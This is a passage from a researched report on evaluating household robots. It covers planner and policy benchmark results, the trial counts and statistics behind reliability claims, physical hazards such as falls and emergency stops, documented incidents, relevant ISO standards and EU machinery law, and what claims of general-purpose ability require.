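GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model, still failed more than half the time in a different test. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues, 2026) used it in three planners and ran 1,350 simulated episodes of seven chores. The planners shared 12 ready-made skills. In some episodes the robot's memory was wrong. For example, it remembered a water jug on the dining table when the jug was in the fridge.

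ReAct chooses one action at a time, using the result of each to choose the next. VLM-TAMP sets intermediate goals and uses a conventional planning program to reach them. Tru-POMDP maintains a list of possible goals and hidden-object locations, and updates it after each action. The last three columns give the share of all episodes with each error, and one episode can contain several errors.

| Planner | Success rate | Average progress | Object put in the wrong place | Object never put where it belonged | Required action missed |
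|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 45.3% | 71.7% | 29.3% | 12.9% | 20.4% |
| VLM-TAMP | 32% | 51% | 26.9% | 34.9% | 32.7% |
| Tru-POMDP | 33% | 56% | 11.1% | 30.4% | 24.4% |

VLM-TAMP sometimes reached the end of its plan and stopped before the chore was finished. ReAct checked the scene more often, but in 46% of its episodes it attempted an action before the robot was ready, such as trying to pick something up without first walking to it. When an object was missing from the house, ReAct sometimes kept searching places where it had already looked.

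ReAct scored 0.71 with accurate memory and 0.52 with outdated memory on a progress measure that falls when the robot uses more actions than a person. The other two planners scored higher with outdated memory. Muriki and colleagues suggest that outdated memory may have prompted useful exploration, but their experiment does not establish this.

Planning scores also depend on how much the model has to perceive for itself. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude models in six everyday situations, first as text and then through a simulated robot. The models behaved well in nearly all the text versions but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled the robot.

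### What single-step scores hide

In *μ0*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared the model of that name with π0 and π0.5 in RoboCasa365, a simulated kitchen benchmark. μ0 learns from video to predict how objects and hands will move, and a second model turns those predictions into robot commands. The tests covered eight single-step tasks, such as closing a fridge, and three longer tasks. The longest, organising condiments, has three steps. Each system attempted every task 50 times.

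| Policy | Average on single-step tasks | Condiments, step 1 | Condiments, step 2 | Condiments, step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 25.25% | 28% | 8% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 42% | 32% | 8% | 0% |
| μ0 | 30.25% | 22% | 6% | 0% |

π0.5 was clearly best at single steps, but its lead over π0 had disappeared by the second condiment step. None of the policies ever completed the third.

The zeros don't show how hard the third and last step is by itself. If a robot has to finish each step before it can complete the next, only 11 of the 150 attempts reached the third step. A step that worked a quarter of the time would have about a 4% chance of failing in all 11, so the third step was probably difficult too. Researchers could measure its difficulty better by starting more attempts just before it, both from a tidy arrangement and with the kitchen as the earlier steps actually leave it.

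### From a simulated score to a real home

Lee and colleagues also tested their policies on a real robot arm, with 20 attempts each at putting objects in a sink, pouring almonds and unfolding a towel. μ0 succeeded in 91.7% of attempts and π0.5 in 80.0%, although π0.5 had done better on the simulated single-step tasks.

This is weak evidence that simulation ranks policies wrongly. The real tasks were different, the robot had trained on them separately, and μ0 led by only seven successes in 60 attempts. BATON, the system that checks handovers between steps, beat a similar planner both in RoboMemArena and on a real arm, though again the tasks differed. A direct comparison would run the same policies on the same chores in a real room and a simulated copy of it.

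The μ0 results show that a success rate measured in simulation can't be assumed to hold for a real robot. μ0 succeeded about three times as often on the real arm as in simulation, because the two tests differed in much more than whether the objects were real. A robot could just as easily do worse in a home than in simulation, especially with wet dishes or thin bags.

Physical mistakes would further lower a planner's success rate on a real robot. Suppose ReAct's 45.3% success rate applied to a chore with ten physical actions, and the robot completed each action 95% of the time without a retry. It would finish the chore in about 27% of attempts (0.453 × 0.95¹⁰).

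Benchmark scores are most useful for comparing systems under the same rules and for choosing which to try on a real robot. The 2026 BEHAVIOR winner's score of 48.2% is strong evidence of progress on long simulated chores with plenty of demonstrations, but it does not mean the system would complete 48.2% of those chores in a real kitchen.

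## How many trials a reliability claim needs

A claim about real homes needs trials in real homes. These cost far more than simulated trials, which cost cents, so developers tend to run few of them. The number they need depends mainly on the success rate they want to claim.

### What a string of successes proves

Suppose a robot completes a chore in all n of its trials. If its true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this is pⁿ. The *95% lower limit* on the success rate is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%:

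lower limit = 0.05^(1/n)

After one filmed success, the lower limit on a robot's success rate, at 95% confidence, is 5%. After ten successes in a row it is 74%, because a robot that fails 26% of the time still has a 5% chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

| Success rate to show | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | At that rate, a robot doing the chore daily fails |
|---|---|---|---|
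| 90% | 29 | 46 | Every 10 days |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | Every 100 days |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | Every 2.7 years |

A robot's true success rate also has to be higher than the rate testers are trying to show. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time would get through 29 trials without a failure only 23% of the time (0.95²⁹). To have a good chance of showing that its success rate is above 90%, testers would need roughly 200 trials and a rule that allows some failures.

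By this standard, Sunday Robotics' 778 successes in 785 garments are strong evidence. The lower limit on the success rate is about 98.3%. This limit applies only to the kinds of garment and the setting that the company tested.

These calculations assume that every attempt is counted. A robot that works 80% of the time has an 11% chance of succeeding in all of its first ten attempts, but over a 90% chance of ten successes in a row at some point in a day of 100 attempts. If a company picks out that stretch for a video, the video shows very little about the robot's reliability. Likewise, the 5% limit for a single success applies only if that success came on the first attempt.

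### An interval for Figure's 30 homes

When some trials fail, testers can give a range for the true success rate. For Figure's 237 successes in 420 trials, the usual approximation is

0.564 ± 1.96 × √(0.564 × 0.436 ÷ 420)

which gives about 52% to 61%. This treats the 420 trials as independent, which they probably weren't. A slippery folding surface or a bed pushed against a wall affects every trial in that home.

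Statisticians describe this with a *within-home correlation*, ρ. It is 0 if trials in the same home are no more alike than trials in different homes, and 1 if all the trials in a home have the same result. With m trials per home, the variance of the overall success rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if all the trials were independent.

If every home had Figure's average of 14 trials and ρ were 0.1, the factor would be 2.3, and the 420 trials would provide as much information as about 183 independent ones. The range would widen to 49% to 64%. If ρ were 0.3, the range would be 46% to 67%.

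Both values of ρ are assumptions. A value of 0.1 would mean that the true success rates of individual homes typically differ from the average by about 16 percentage points, which seems plausible for homes with different furniture. Outsiders can't calculate ρ because the reported counts are by chore rather than by home. Figure could make that possible by publishing the result and home number for each trial.

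Extra trials in the same homes help only up to a point. With ρ = 0.1, even an unlimited number of trials in 30 homes would be equivalent to no more than 300 independent ones (30 ÷ 0.1). Figure ran 420 trials in 30 homes. It would have learned more from 300 trials spread over 100 homes, which would be equivalent to 250 independent trials.

The 48-point gap between Figure's two models would be too large to be due to chance even if results were so clustered that every trial in a home had the same outcome. But the robots completed 94 of 140 bed-making runs and 87 of 140 towel runs, a difference too small to establish that beds were easier.

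### What makes a trial sound

A confidence interval accounts only for chance. It does not correct for a tester who unintentionally gives the new policy the easier towels. The Toyota Research Institute took unusual care to avoid this kind of bias in a large comparison of robot policies, reported in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025).

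Testers have to define success, including the time limit, before they start. In the Toyota tests, robots turned a mug the right way up more often in reality than in simulation, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The simulator had ended attempts at a fixed time, while a person decided when to end the real ones. When the researchers applied the simulator's limit to the real recordings, the real success rate dropped to a level similar to the simulated one.

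To compare policies fairly, the team tested them in small batches. In each batch, every policy attempted the same starting arrangement once, in random order, so any change in light during the day affected all the policies about equally. Between attempts, the tester put the objects back by matching the live camera picture to a stored image of the arrangement.

The tester also did not know which policy was running. This matters more with robots than in many other experiments, because the tester resets the scene, may decide when to give up, and often judges the result. A tester who expects the new model to do better may wait a little longer for it to finish.

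Scorers make mistakes too. Barreiros and colleagues had other people recheck about 27% of nearly 2,700 real attempts, and the two sets of scores disagreed about success in 2.31% of them. That hardly matters when comparing a policy that succeeds 40% of the time with one that succeeds 60% of the time, but it would be a serious problem for a claim of 99% reliability, because the scoring errors could outnumber the robot's failures.

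The test homes need to be ones that developers haven't used to train the policy or to choose between versions of it. Suppose a company tries ten equally good versions, each with a true success rate of 50%, in 50 trials each. The best of the ten will score about 61% on average, so publishing that score would overstate the true rate by about 11 points. A fresh set of trials of the chosen version would remove the bias.

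Figure's 30-home test met most of these conditions but did not match starting positions between the two models. According to 腾讯科技, every trial had a different arrangement. This does not necessarily favour either model, but it adds noise that matching would remove.

### The Toyota Research Institute study

Barreiros and colleagues tested whether a policy learns a task better if it has first trained on many others. They compared *large behaviour models*, which are policies pretrained on demonstrations of hundreds of tasks (here about 1,700 hours of data), with policies of the same design trained from scratch on a single task.

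The robot was a pair of arms at a table. Some tasks were short, such as moving a kiwi fruit to the centre of the table. In one of the longest, the robot had to core an apple, take a knife from a crock and unsheathe it, slice the apple, then wipe the knife and put it away. The team ran 1,800 attempts on the real robot, 50 for each combination of task, policy and test condition. They also ran over 47,000 in simulation, usually 200 per combination. They aimed for tasks hard enough that policies would succeed about half the time, since a task that every policy completes can't show which policy is better.

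The table compares the success rates of fine-tuned large behaviour models with those of single-task policies. "Changed" conditions include different lighting, colours and camera positions.

| Tasks | Fine-tuned model better | No clear difference | Fine-tuned model worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| In pretraining data, real | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| In pretraining data, simulated | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| In pretraining data, simulated, changed | 10 | 5 | 1 |
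| New long tasks, real | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| New long tasks, simulated | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| New long tasks, simulated, changed | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The fine-tuned models were clearly better in every group when the researchers pooled its tasks, but the results on individual tasks were often unclear. Rivière and Denain summarise the study as showing that the pretrained model "matched or outperformed specialists on nearly all tasks", but in many of those matches the test could not distinguish the two policies. A real difference of ten points could easily go undetected in 50 trials.

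Pretraining also reduced the number of demonstrations needed. In setting a breakfast table, a pretrained model fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations made more progress than a single-task policy trained on all of them. The single-task policy never completed the task. Without fine-tuning, however, the large behaviour models did not consistently beat single-task policies.

One of the two "worse" results reflects a real fault. The robot had to turn a cup upside down, and in 89 of 200 attempts it never moved from its starting position. The other result, for stacking plates, could be due to chance, because the researchers found no particular pattern of failure and had not adjusted their statistical tests for the number of tasks.

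Barreiros and colleagues warn on their project page that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. They note that with 50 attempts, the confidence interval is generally 20 to 30 percentage points wide. Many robot comparisons use only 10 or 20 attempts per task.

Even in this study, the researchers trained each policy only once, so the results don't show how much a second training run would have differed. They also discovered after testing that a coding error had incorrectly scaled some of the pretraining data. Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, so they checked the error's effect in a smaller simulated experiment. The error made little difference under ordinary conditions, but the corrected model did better when conditions changed.

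The institute has since put a large behaviour model on a humanoid robot, Atlas. Toyota (2025) describes a video, made with Boston Dynamics, in which Atlas unpacks parts from a crate and sorts them while somebody moves the box and partly closes it. The video shows that the approach can work on a walking robot, but it is a demonstration rather than a trial like those above. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies* (2026), a paper on training such models with several kinds of data, credits different people with running the evaluations and checking their quality.

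In April 2026, the researchers released *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models for multitask dexterous manipulation*, which records whether each attempt in the original study succeeded, so others can recalculate the success rates or try a different statistical test. Household robot companies could publish the same kind of file without revealing anything about their models.

### Stopping a comparison early

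Testers can save time by stopping once one policy is clearly ahead, but they can't rely on an ordinary significance test after each batch. A single test wrongly finds a difference between two equal policies 5% of the time. If testers check the results ten times and stop at the first significant difference, the error rate rises to about 19%.

*Sequential tests* let testers check results repeatedly while limiting the chance of a false positive. In a simple version, the testers run two policies from the same starting arrangement and ignore pairs in which both succeed or both fail. They start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.5 whenever the new policy wins a pair, and halve it whenever the old one does. If the policies are equally good, each is as likely to win, so the score stays the same on average ((1.5 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 1). The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however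 often the testers check.

The new policy could reach a score of 20 by winning eight pairs in a row (1.5⁸ ≈ 26). If the policies are closely matched, the score may not reach 20 before the planned trials run out, and the testers should then report that the comparison was inconclusive.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) develops a more efficient sequential test for comparing robot policies, meaning one that checks the results as trials accumulate. It notes that Barnard's test, a powerful standard method for comparing success rates, offers no direct way to choose the number of trials beforehand. Barreiros and colleagues also tested sequentially, using an older test that also limits the chance of a false finding to 5%. When they compared three policies, they made each of the three pairwise tests stricter to keep the combined error rate at 5%.

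Early stopping is best suited to choosing between policies. If testers stop when one policy is far ahead, its measured success rate is likely to be too high, so they need more trials to estimate how reliable it is.

### Sharing the work between laboratories

A company that tests its own robot in its own rooms may choose conditions that suit it, even if the trials are blind. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, spread the testing over seven universities that all had the same model of robot arm. A comparison works as follows:

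1. A central server picks two policies at random and gives the evaluator a network address for each, without identifying them.
2. The evaluator arranges a scene and writes an instruction.
3. The arm attempts the task with each policy in turn, starting from closely matched positions.
4. The evaluator gives each attempt a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better policy and explains the choice.

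Evaluators can choose any task and scene they like, so the results depend less on one room than in an ordinary laboratory test. But a policy might win often just because it happened to get easy opponents or tasks. The usual way to rank competitors from pairwise results, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each policy a strength θ and sets the probability that A beats B at

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

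A policy whose strength score is 1 higher than its opponent's wins 73% of their comparisons under this model. The scores adjust for the opponents each policy faced but treat all tasks alike. Atreya and colleagues therefore added a difficulty for each of several kinds of task, and an adjustment for policies that are unusually good or bad at one kind. Their software estimates all of these from the evaluators' preferences. A task that neither policy can do then has little effect on the ranking.

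RoboArena's first test used seven policies and 612 comparisons. To check the ranking, the researchers also ran every policy on every task, for a total of 4,284 attempts. RoboArena's ranking was closer to the ranking from this exhaustive test than a conventional evaluation's ranking was with the same number of attempts.

A ranking does not show whether any of the policies is reliable, since the best of the seven could still fail most of the time. The arm also stood on a movable table, so the network tested neither walking nor whole chores. To extend the method to homes, organisers would need to find households with compatible robots and define success, as well as collect preference votes.

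### Whether such trials cost too much

Barreiros and colleagues say that relying on real trials alone while developing a policy is "prohibitively expensive and time consuming." The cost is easier to justify for testing a finished product. Suppose a kitchen run takes four minutes, like Figure's, and a person needs ten minutes to reset the room. Then 29 trials take about seven hours, and 299 take about 70. Even 2,995 trials would take about 700 hours, or $35,000 in wages at an assumed $50 an hour. Homes and robots would add to that, but the total would still be small compared with Figure's $3.5 billion for computing power.

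The objection is stronger when a model changes every few weeks, because a result applies only to the version tested. Developers can use simulation and short real trials to choose between versions, then run the large trial on the one they intend to release. They can also automate some of the work. AutoEval uses a learned model to judge success and a separate policy to reset the scene, so the robot can keep testing without a person beside it. Automatic scoring still needs checking, for the same reason human scoring does.

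Many useful claims don't require thousands of trials. Rivière and Denain think a robot that could do laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability would open up a large consumer market, even at about $20,000. A company could test that threshold with a few hundred attempts spread across as many homes as it can reach.

For a claim of 99.9% reliability, the cheapest source of trials may be robots that customers already own. A thousand robots doing one chore a day would produce the 2,995 results needed in three days, from far more varied homes than any company is likely to rent. But the company would have to count the runs in which a remote operator helped and the failures that owners cleaned up without reporting.

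## Failures that can injure people or damage the home

A success rate gives every failure the same weight, so dropping a sock counts the same as dropping a pan of hot oil. The rate can also leave out harm done during a successful run, such as when a robot loads every plate into the dishwasher but steps on a pet while doing so. Figure's counts from the 30 homes don't separate failures that involved a safety intervention from those in which a towel landed outside the basket.

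### How rare failures add up across many robots

The number of harmful failures depends on three quantities:

harmful failures per day = actions per day × failure rate per action × share of failures that cause harm

Suppose a robot makes 200 handling actions a day and gets 99.9% of them right, so that it fails once every five days on average. If one failure in a hundred breaks something or hurts someone, the robot does harm about once every 500 days, which an owner might accept. But NEO received 10,000 preorders in five days, and a company with that many such robots would have 20 harmful failures a day, or 7,300 a year.

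The table compares this robot with two others. All the rates are assumptions.

| Robot, at 200 actions a day | Failures per action | Share of failures that cause harm | Harmful failures, one robot | Harmful failures, 10,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.1% | 1% | Every 500 days | 20 a day |
| Clumsy, but weak and slow | 1% | 0.01% | Every 5,000 days | 2 a day |
| Precise, but strong and fast | 0.01% | 20% | Every 250 days | 40 a day |

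The clumsy robot fails 100 times as often as the precise one but causes harm only a twentieth as often, so anyone choosing by success rate would pick the more dangerous robot.

"Harm" here still includes both a chipped mug and a burn. If one harmful failure in 1,000 sends somebody to a doctor, the 10,000 robots in the first row would cause about seven of these injuries a year, or one per 100 million actions. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, testers would need about 300 million actions without an injury, which would take roughly 4,100 robots a year to complete. A company can't run such a trial before it starts selling, so it has to identify the hazards in advance and limit each one.

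### Hazards in ordinary chores

A robot that grips too hard can break a glass or bruise a hand. It has to press with about 5 newtons on each side to hold a wet 200-gram wine glass with a friction coefficient of 0.2 (0.2 × 9.8 ÷ 0.4). NEO's fingers can exert up to 45 newtons. A fixed limit of 10 newtons would make breakages less likely, but the robot would then struggle to open a jar. The limit therefore has to change with the object, and a robot that mistakes a glass for a steel cup will apply the steel cup's limit to the glass.

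A robot can pinch people in its joints or between its body and the furniture. In Figure's kitchen video, the robot closed a drawer with its hip. If a child's fingers were in the drawer, touch sensors in the robot's hands would not detect them. Designers can cover the joints and leave gaps too wide to trap a finger. They can also make the robot stop when it meets unexpected resistance anywhere on its body.

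Tasks involving hot appliances are harder to make safe than folding a towel because stopping the robot may not prevent harm. If it freezes with a pan on the hob, it can start a fire. A cautious company could keep its robots away from hot liquids, or let them carry a kettle only when nobody is within reach. Water can damage the robot's electronics, and if it splashes on the floor, people and robots can slip.

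Some failures hurt people only later. If a robot drops a toy on the stairs and doesn't notice, someone may trip over it an hour later. In a tidying test with 14 toys, the robot would lose one-fourteenth of the progress score for that mistake. The robot could count what it picks up and puts down, and search its route if the numbers differ. It could also follow a rule never to put anything on the stairs, though that wouldn't prevent accidental drops.

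Children and pets move suddenly and may be too low for the robot's cameras to see, especially when it is carrying a box. If a robot needs two seconds to reach a safe position, it has to detect, at least 3.2 metres away, an adult walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second. For a child running at 3 metres per second, the distance is 6 metres, which is longer than many kitchens. A home robot therefore can't rely on keeping its distance and has to be reasonably safe to bump into.

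### What 1X's hands can prevent

Hardware can limit the damage when a policy makes a mistake. 1X's *NEO's Hands* (July 2026) describes a hand with 25 joints, including three at the wrist. Motors in the forearm move the fingers by pulling tendons, which keeps the fingers light.

The gears matter most for safety. Many robot hands use gear ratios of 100:1 or 200:1, which let a small motor push hard. A person who pushes back on such a finger has to turn the motor through the gears, and the motor's inertia felt at the finger grows with the square of the ratio. NEO's hands use ratios of about 5:1 to 15:1. With the same motor, the inertia felt at the finger would be a hundredth as large at 10:1 as at 100:1. A hand with low gearing needs a stronger motor, which cancels part of the gain, but the finger still gives way much more easily.

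Low gearing also lets the hand measure force through its joints, because less of the force is lost to friction. Sensors in the skin also measure where contact occurs, the pressure, and any sideways pull, which is an early sign of slipping. The company rates the hands as waterproof, so NEO can work at a sink, though water may also splash its arms and chest.

1X has filmed the fingers yielding when somebody slaps them, hits them with a hammer or shuts them in a drawer. This is good evidence that the hand can survive a blow, and a finger that yields should hurt less when a person runs into it. But the company doesn't report how much force a person would feel in a collision, and the hand can still squeeze as hard as the policy commands. The wrist's torque of 17.75 newton-metres produces about 118 newtons 15 cm from the joint, roughly the weight of 12 kg.

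A robot with a gentle grip can still put a kettle down on the edge of a table, where it could fall. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) similarly argues that, even with its new hands, NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

### Why an emergency stop can make a robot fall

A walking robot needs power to balance, so an emergency stop that cuts the power makes it fall. Somebody may well press the stop button because a child is too close, and the robot could then fall on the child. An industrial arm bolted to the floor, by contrast, is usually safest with its power off, because its brakes hold it still.

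If a robot as tall as NEO (about 1.68 metres) toppled like a rigid pole from a lean of five degrees, it would hit the floor in a little over a second, with its head moving at about 7 metres per second. A real robot's knees would probably buckle, so it might fall faster and in a less predictable direction.

Safety engineers distinguish between a *category 0* stop, which cuts power at once, and a *category 1* stop, which moves the machine to a safe position before cutting power. A walking robot needs a category 1 stop so that it can sit or kneel before the power is cut. This works only if the motors, battery and balance software still function, and a fault in one of them may be the reason for the stop.

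Agility Robotics uses controlled sitting in Digit 5, a workplace humanoid it unveiled in September 2026. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the robot watches for people and then moves out of the way, stops or lowers itself to a seated position. In the company's video, it drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. This suits a warehouse where people pass only occasionally. A home robot that knelt whenever a child came near might never finish clearing the table, and it would have to put down any plates it was carrying before it knelt.

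A lighter robot is less dangerous when it falls. China Daily's *Robotics companies eye homes as potential market* (2026) describes an 88 cm, 15 kg home robot. If its weight is spread evenly, it releases about 65 joules when it topples, compared with about 250 for the 30 kg NEO. However, a robot that short can barely see over a kitchen counter, and it can't safely lift much.

Soft covers reduce the force of a collision by lengthening the distance over which the moving part stops. The average force is the energy divided by that distance. If an arm hits someone with 2 joules of energy and stops within 5 millimetres, the force averages 400 newtons. If padding lengthens the stopping distance to 20 millimetres, the average drops to 100 newtons. Moving slowly also helps, because energy grows with the square of speed, and Merritt notes that NEO moves slowly. But the same padding can do little when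 a whole robot falls on someone with over 100 times as much energy.

A robot on a wheeled base is much less likely to fall, since the base normally stays upright without power. It can still tip if it reaches too far with a heavy load or rolls off the top stair. For a home on one floor, wheels are probably the safer choice, at least until tests show that walking robots sit down reliably after a fault.

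### Documented incidents

In June 2026 a humanoid robot kicked a small child in the stomach at a public demonstration in China. *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026), a Polish article, describes the kick as an accident during a martial-arts display and reports that it ended well. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was working "as intended". Nothing stopped the routine when a child came within reach. If the engineers are right, the robot performed its routine correctly, and a success rate would have counted the kick as a success.

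A fall can damage a robot in ways that create new hazards. In August a Chinese robot training for a competition ran into a wall, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks, as Landymore (2026) reports in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen*. Sparks like these would be more dangerous in a home, near furniture such as a sofa.

Figure's former head of product safety sued the company in November 2025. He alleged that Figure dismissed him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning robot had gashed a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026), a profile of Adcock, lists a safety lawsuit among the company's controversies.

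Another lawsuit concerns a damaged Airbnb rental. *Contract Workers Sue SF Robotics Startup Run By Ex-Cruise CEO* (Maxwell, 2026) mentions it as an earlier case against the Bot Company, a San Francisco start-up. The suit alone does not show that a robot did the damage.

These cases show what can go wrong but not how often. Calculating a rate would require the number of hours robots have worked near people and reports of minor accidents that never reach the news. Warehouses have a longer record, and Tangermann notes that robots there have been involved in injuries, fires and, in extreme cases, deaths.

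### Standards and law in December 2026

The main international safety standard for home robots is ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The 2014 edition covers personal care robots. Its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, has a wider scope. The final draft was awaiting approval in June 2026, but the new edition may already be out, because by August the testing company Intertek was advertising a webinar, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, on an "updated EN ISO 13482:2026 standard". The webinar also covers UL 3300, a North American standard that matters for NEO because its first customers are in the United States.

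ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), an earlier draft of the revision, describes the evidence a manufacturer needs. The manufacturer has to assess the risks of the particular robot and its use. For each hazard, it should first make the design safer, then add protective functions, then give users instructions, and it has to verify that these measures work. The draft's contents list includes power failure, instability while carrying a load, collisions and autonomous decisions.

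This method takes severity into account, which a success rate does not. The required reliability of a protective function depends on how bad the injury could be, how likely it is and whether the person could avoid it. Under ISO 13849-1, which the draft cites, a function at performance level d must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. If the robot in the first row of the table works ten hours a day, it does harm once in 5,000 hours. The two rates measure different things, but the gap suggests why engineers put force and speed limits in a separate, simpler system instead of relying on the learned policy.

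The draft's scope is "limited primarily to human safety", so a robot could comply with it and still break plates. It also warns manufacturers to check whether standard data on how fast people approach a machine suit the robot's users, especially children and elderly people.

A separate ISO draft standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), covers robots that have to balance. Work on it began in July 2025, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, an earlier stage than the ISO 13482 revision had reached. It will require manufacturers to address the significant hazards of normal use and foreseeable misuse, but only in workplaces that restrict public access. For household robots, it refers manufacturers to standards such as ISO 13482. It also excludes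 robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control.

Manufacturers of walking home robots therefore have no dedicated balance standard to follow. According to The Robot Report, a study group at the engineering organisation IEEE has called for measures of stability, test methods and rules for how a robot should respond to a fall. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while standards and cybersecurity received less attention.

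ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but the EU Machinery Regulation is law and applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, machinery sold in the EU has to meet the 2006 Machinery Directive, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains. The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment to the EU's AI rules, did not change the 2027 date. In *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*, Intertek expects the EU to add AI safety duties for machinery later, through further legislation under the Machinery Regulation.

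Before selling a machine under the regulation, the manufacturer must show that the machine meets the essential health and safety requirements. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and supplies clear instructions, according to the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA. The regulation excludes some electrical household appliances that other EU laws cover, so a company must first determine which rules apply to its robot.

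Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but the certification firm Nemko says that an AI system performing a safety function requires an outside assessor. The French safety organisation EUROGIP gives the example of a vision system that detects people. A learned detector that stops the robot when a child approaches might therefore need an outside assessor, though a policy that only folds towels would not obviously need one. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*, the category covers "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning", but it is less clear how that applies to a model that stops learning before sale.

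Manufacturers of machines with self-evolving behaviour must also log safety-relevant decisions and ensure that a person can still intervene, according to Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026). After an accident in a home, these logs could help investigators determine whether the robot's control policy, a remote operator or a failed sensor was responsible.

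## What a claim of general-purpose ability has to show

A robot can be safe and reliable and still do only one chore, like the towel-folding robots in laundries. Companies that call a robot "general-purpose" are claiming much more, but they use the term in several senses, and each sense requires different evidence.

### What "general-purpose" can mean

Sometimes "general-purpose" describes a robot's body. The roboticist Rodney Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* quotes Figure's chief executive, who wants "one humanoid robot with a general interface, serving millions of tasks" instead of a different machine for each. A human-shaped robot fits rooms and tools made for people, so it could in principle do most of the work people do. A fully teleoperated demonstration is fair evidence for this claim about the body.

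Physical Intelligence called π0, released in 2024, a "general-purpose robot foundation model". The company calls π0.7 general-purpose "in the sense that it can control a wide variety of different robots" and do many different tasks with them. A model can meet that definition without doing any task that was absent from its training data.

Ai and colleagues also set a harder standard in the same announcement. They say a true generalist should have all its trained skills ready to use and "be able to recombine them to solve new tasks".

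A household would probably expect a "general-purpose" robot to do most chores in most homes. Physical Intelligence's long-term goal of a world in which "users can simply ask robots" for what they want is close to this. But the term also appears on products that fall far short of it. A headline in June called GigaAI's SeeLight S1 China's first "general-purpose" humanoid robot, although the robots had trained for their chores in the same apartment where they demonstrated them.

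### Epoch AI's review of household tasks

In February 2026 Rivière and Denain rated how well robots could do six household tasks. For each task they considered whichever robot did it best, and they used five levels:

1. Early research stage: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
2. Significant limits in lab: robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints.
3. Validated in lab: robots have most of the skills and are reasonably reliable in controlled settings.
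4. Pilot deployment: robots do the task in the real world, in a limited area or role.
5. Production deployment: robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value and acceptable safety and quality.

No household task rated higher than level 3.

| Task | Level | Main gap in February 2026 | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook simple meals | 1 | No pasta or salad, except by specialised machines; no learning of new recipes from a few demonstrations | Physical Intelligence's robots grilled a cheese sandwich, peeled vegetables and sliced a zucchini |
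| Water plants | 2 | Spills, water on the leaves, no test on new plants | No clear change |
| Clean a kitchen | 2 | No robot had loaded a dishwasher, put clean items away and wiped the surfaces | A robot with MEM put food away, washed dishes by hand and wiped the counter |
| Take out the trash | 2 | No robot had taken the bag out of an indoor bin or closed it | π0.7 took the bag out and fitted a new one |
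| Fold basic laundry | 3 | No commercial robot folded the full range of clothes | Weave's robots fold several kinds of garment for customers, with remote help |
| Tidy a bedroom | 3 | Robots often failed at the first try | Figure tested bed-making and toy-tidying in 30 unfamiliar homes |

The case for a higher rating is strongest for laundry. Weave's paid work in a laundromat looks like a pilot deployment, although the ratings are for autonomous robots and Weave's robots still get help from remote employees. The other ratings are probably still right, but some of the reasons for them are out of date. Rivière and Denain objected that people had peeled and cut the ingredients in the best cooking demonstrations, and π0.7 can now do some of that work. They also found that robots had used hardly any kitchen appliances apart from dishwashers, but π0.7 has since operated an espresso machine, a toaster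 oven and an air fryer.

Even six ratings of 5 would not establish that a general-purpose robot exists, because a different robot could earn each one.

Rivière and Denain argue that transfer is the main bottleneck between demonstrations and deployment, and that "unless transfer is explicitly shown, it should not be assumed." Unlike a factory, a home keeps changing, and owners won't want to retrain a robot whenever they buy new pans or a different duvet. Walking and driving transfer more easily than manipulation because they tolerate larger errors. A robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

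The advice is sound, but transfer is probably not the only bottleneck, because better transfer would not fix a robot that is unreliable at familiar chores. Figure's robots transferred to 30 new homes but failed 44% of their trials. Physical Intelligence trained its Robot Olympics policies for the exact tasks they attempted, and they still failed about half the time.

### π0.7 on untrained tasks

The strongest evidence that a robot model can do household tasks it was not trained to do comes from π0.7. Ai and colleagues first tested it on short tasks for which they had collected no robot data, such as pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker and wiping a pair of headphones. π0.7 could do these from a simple instruction.

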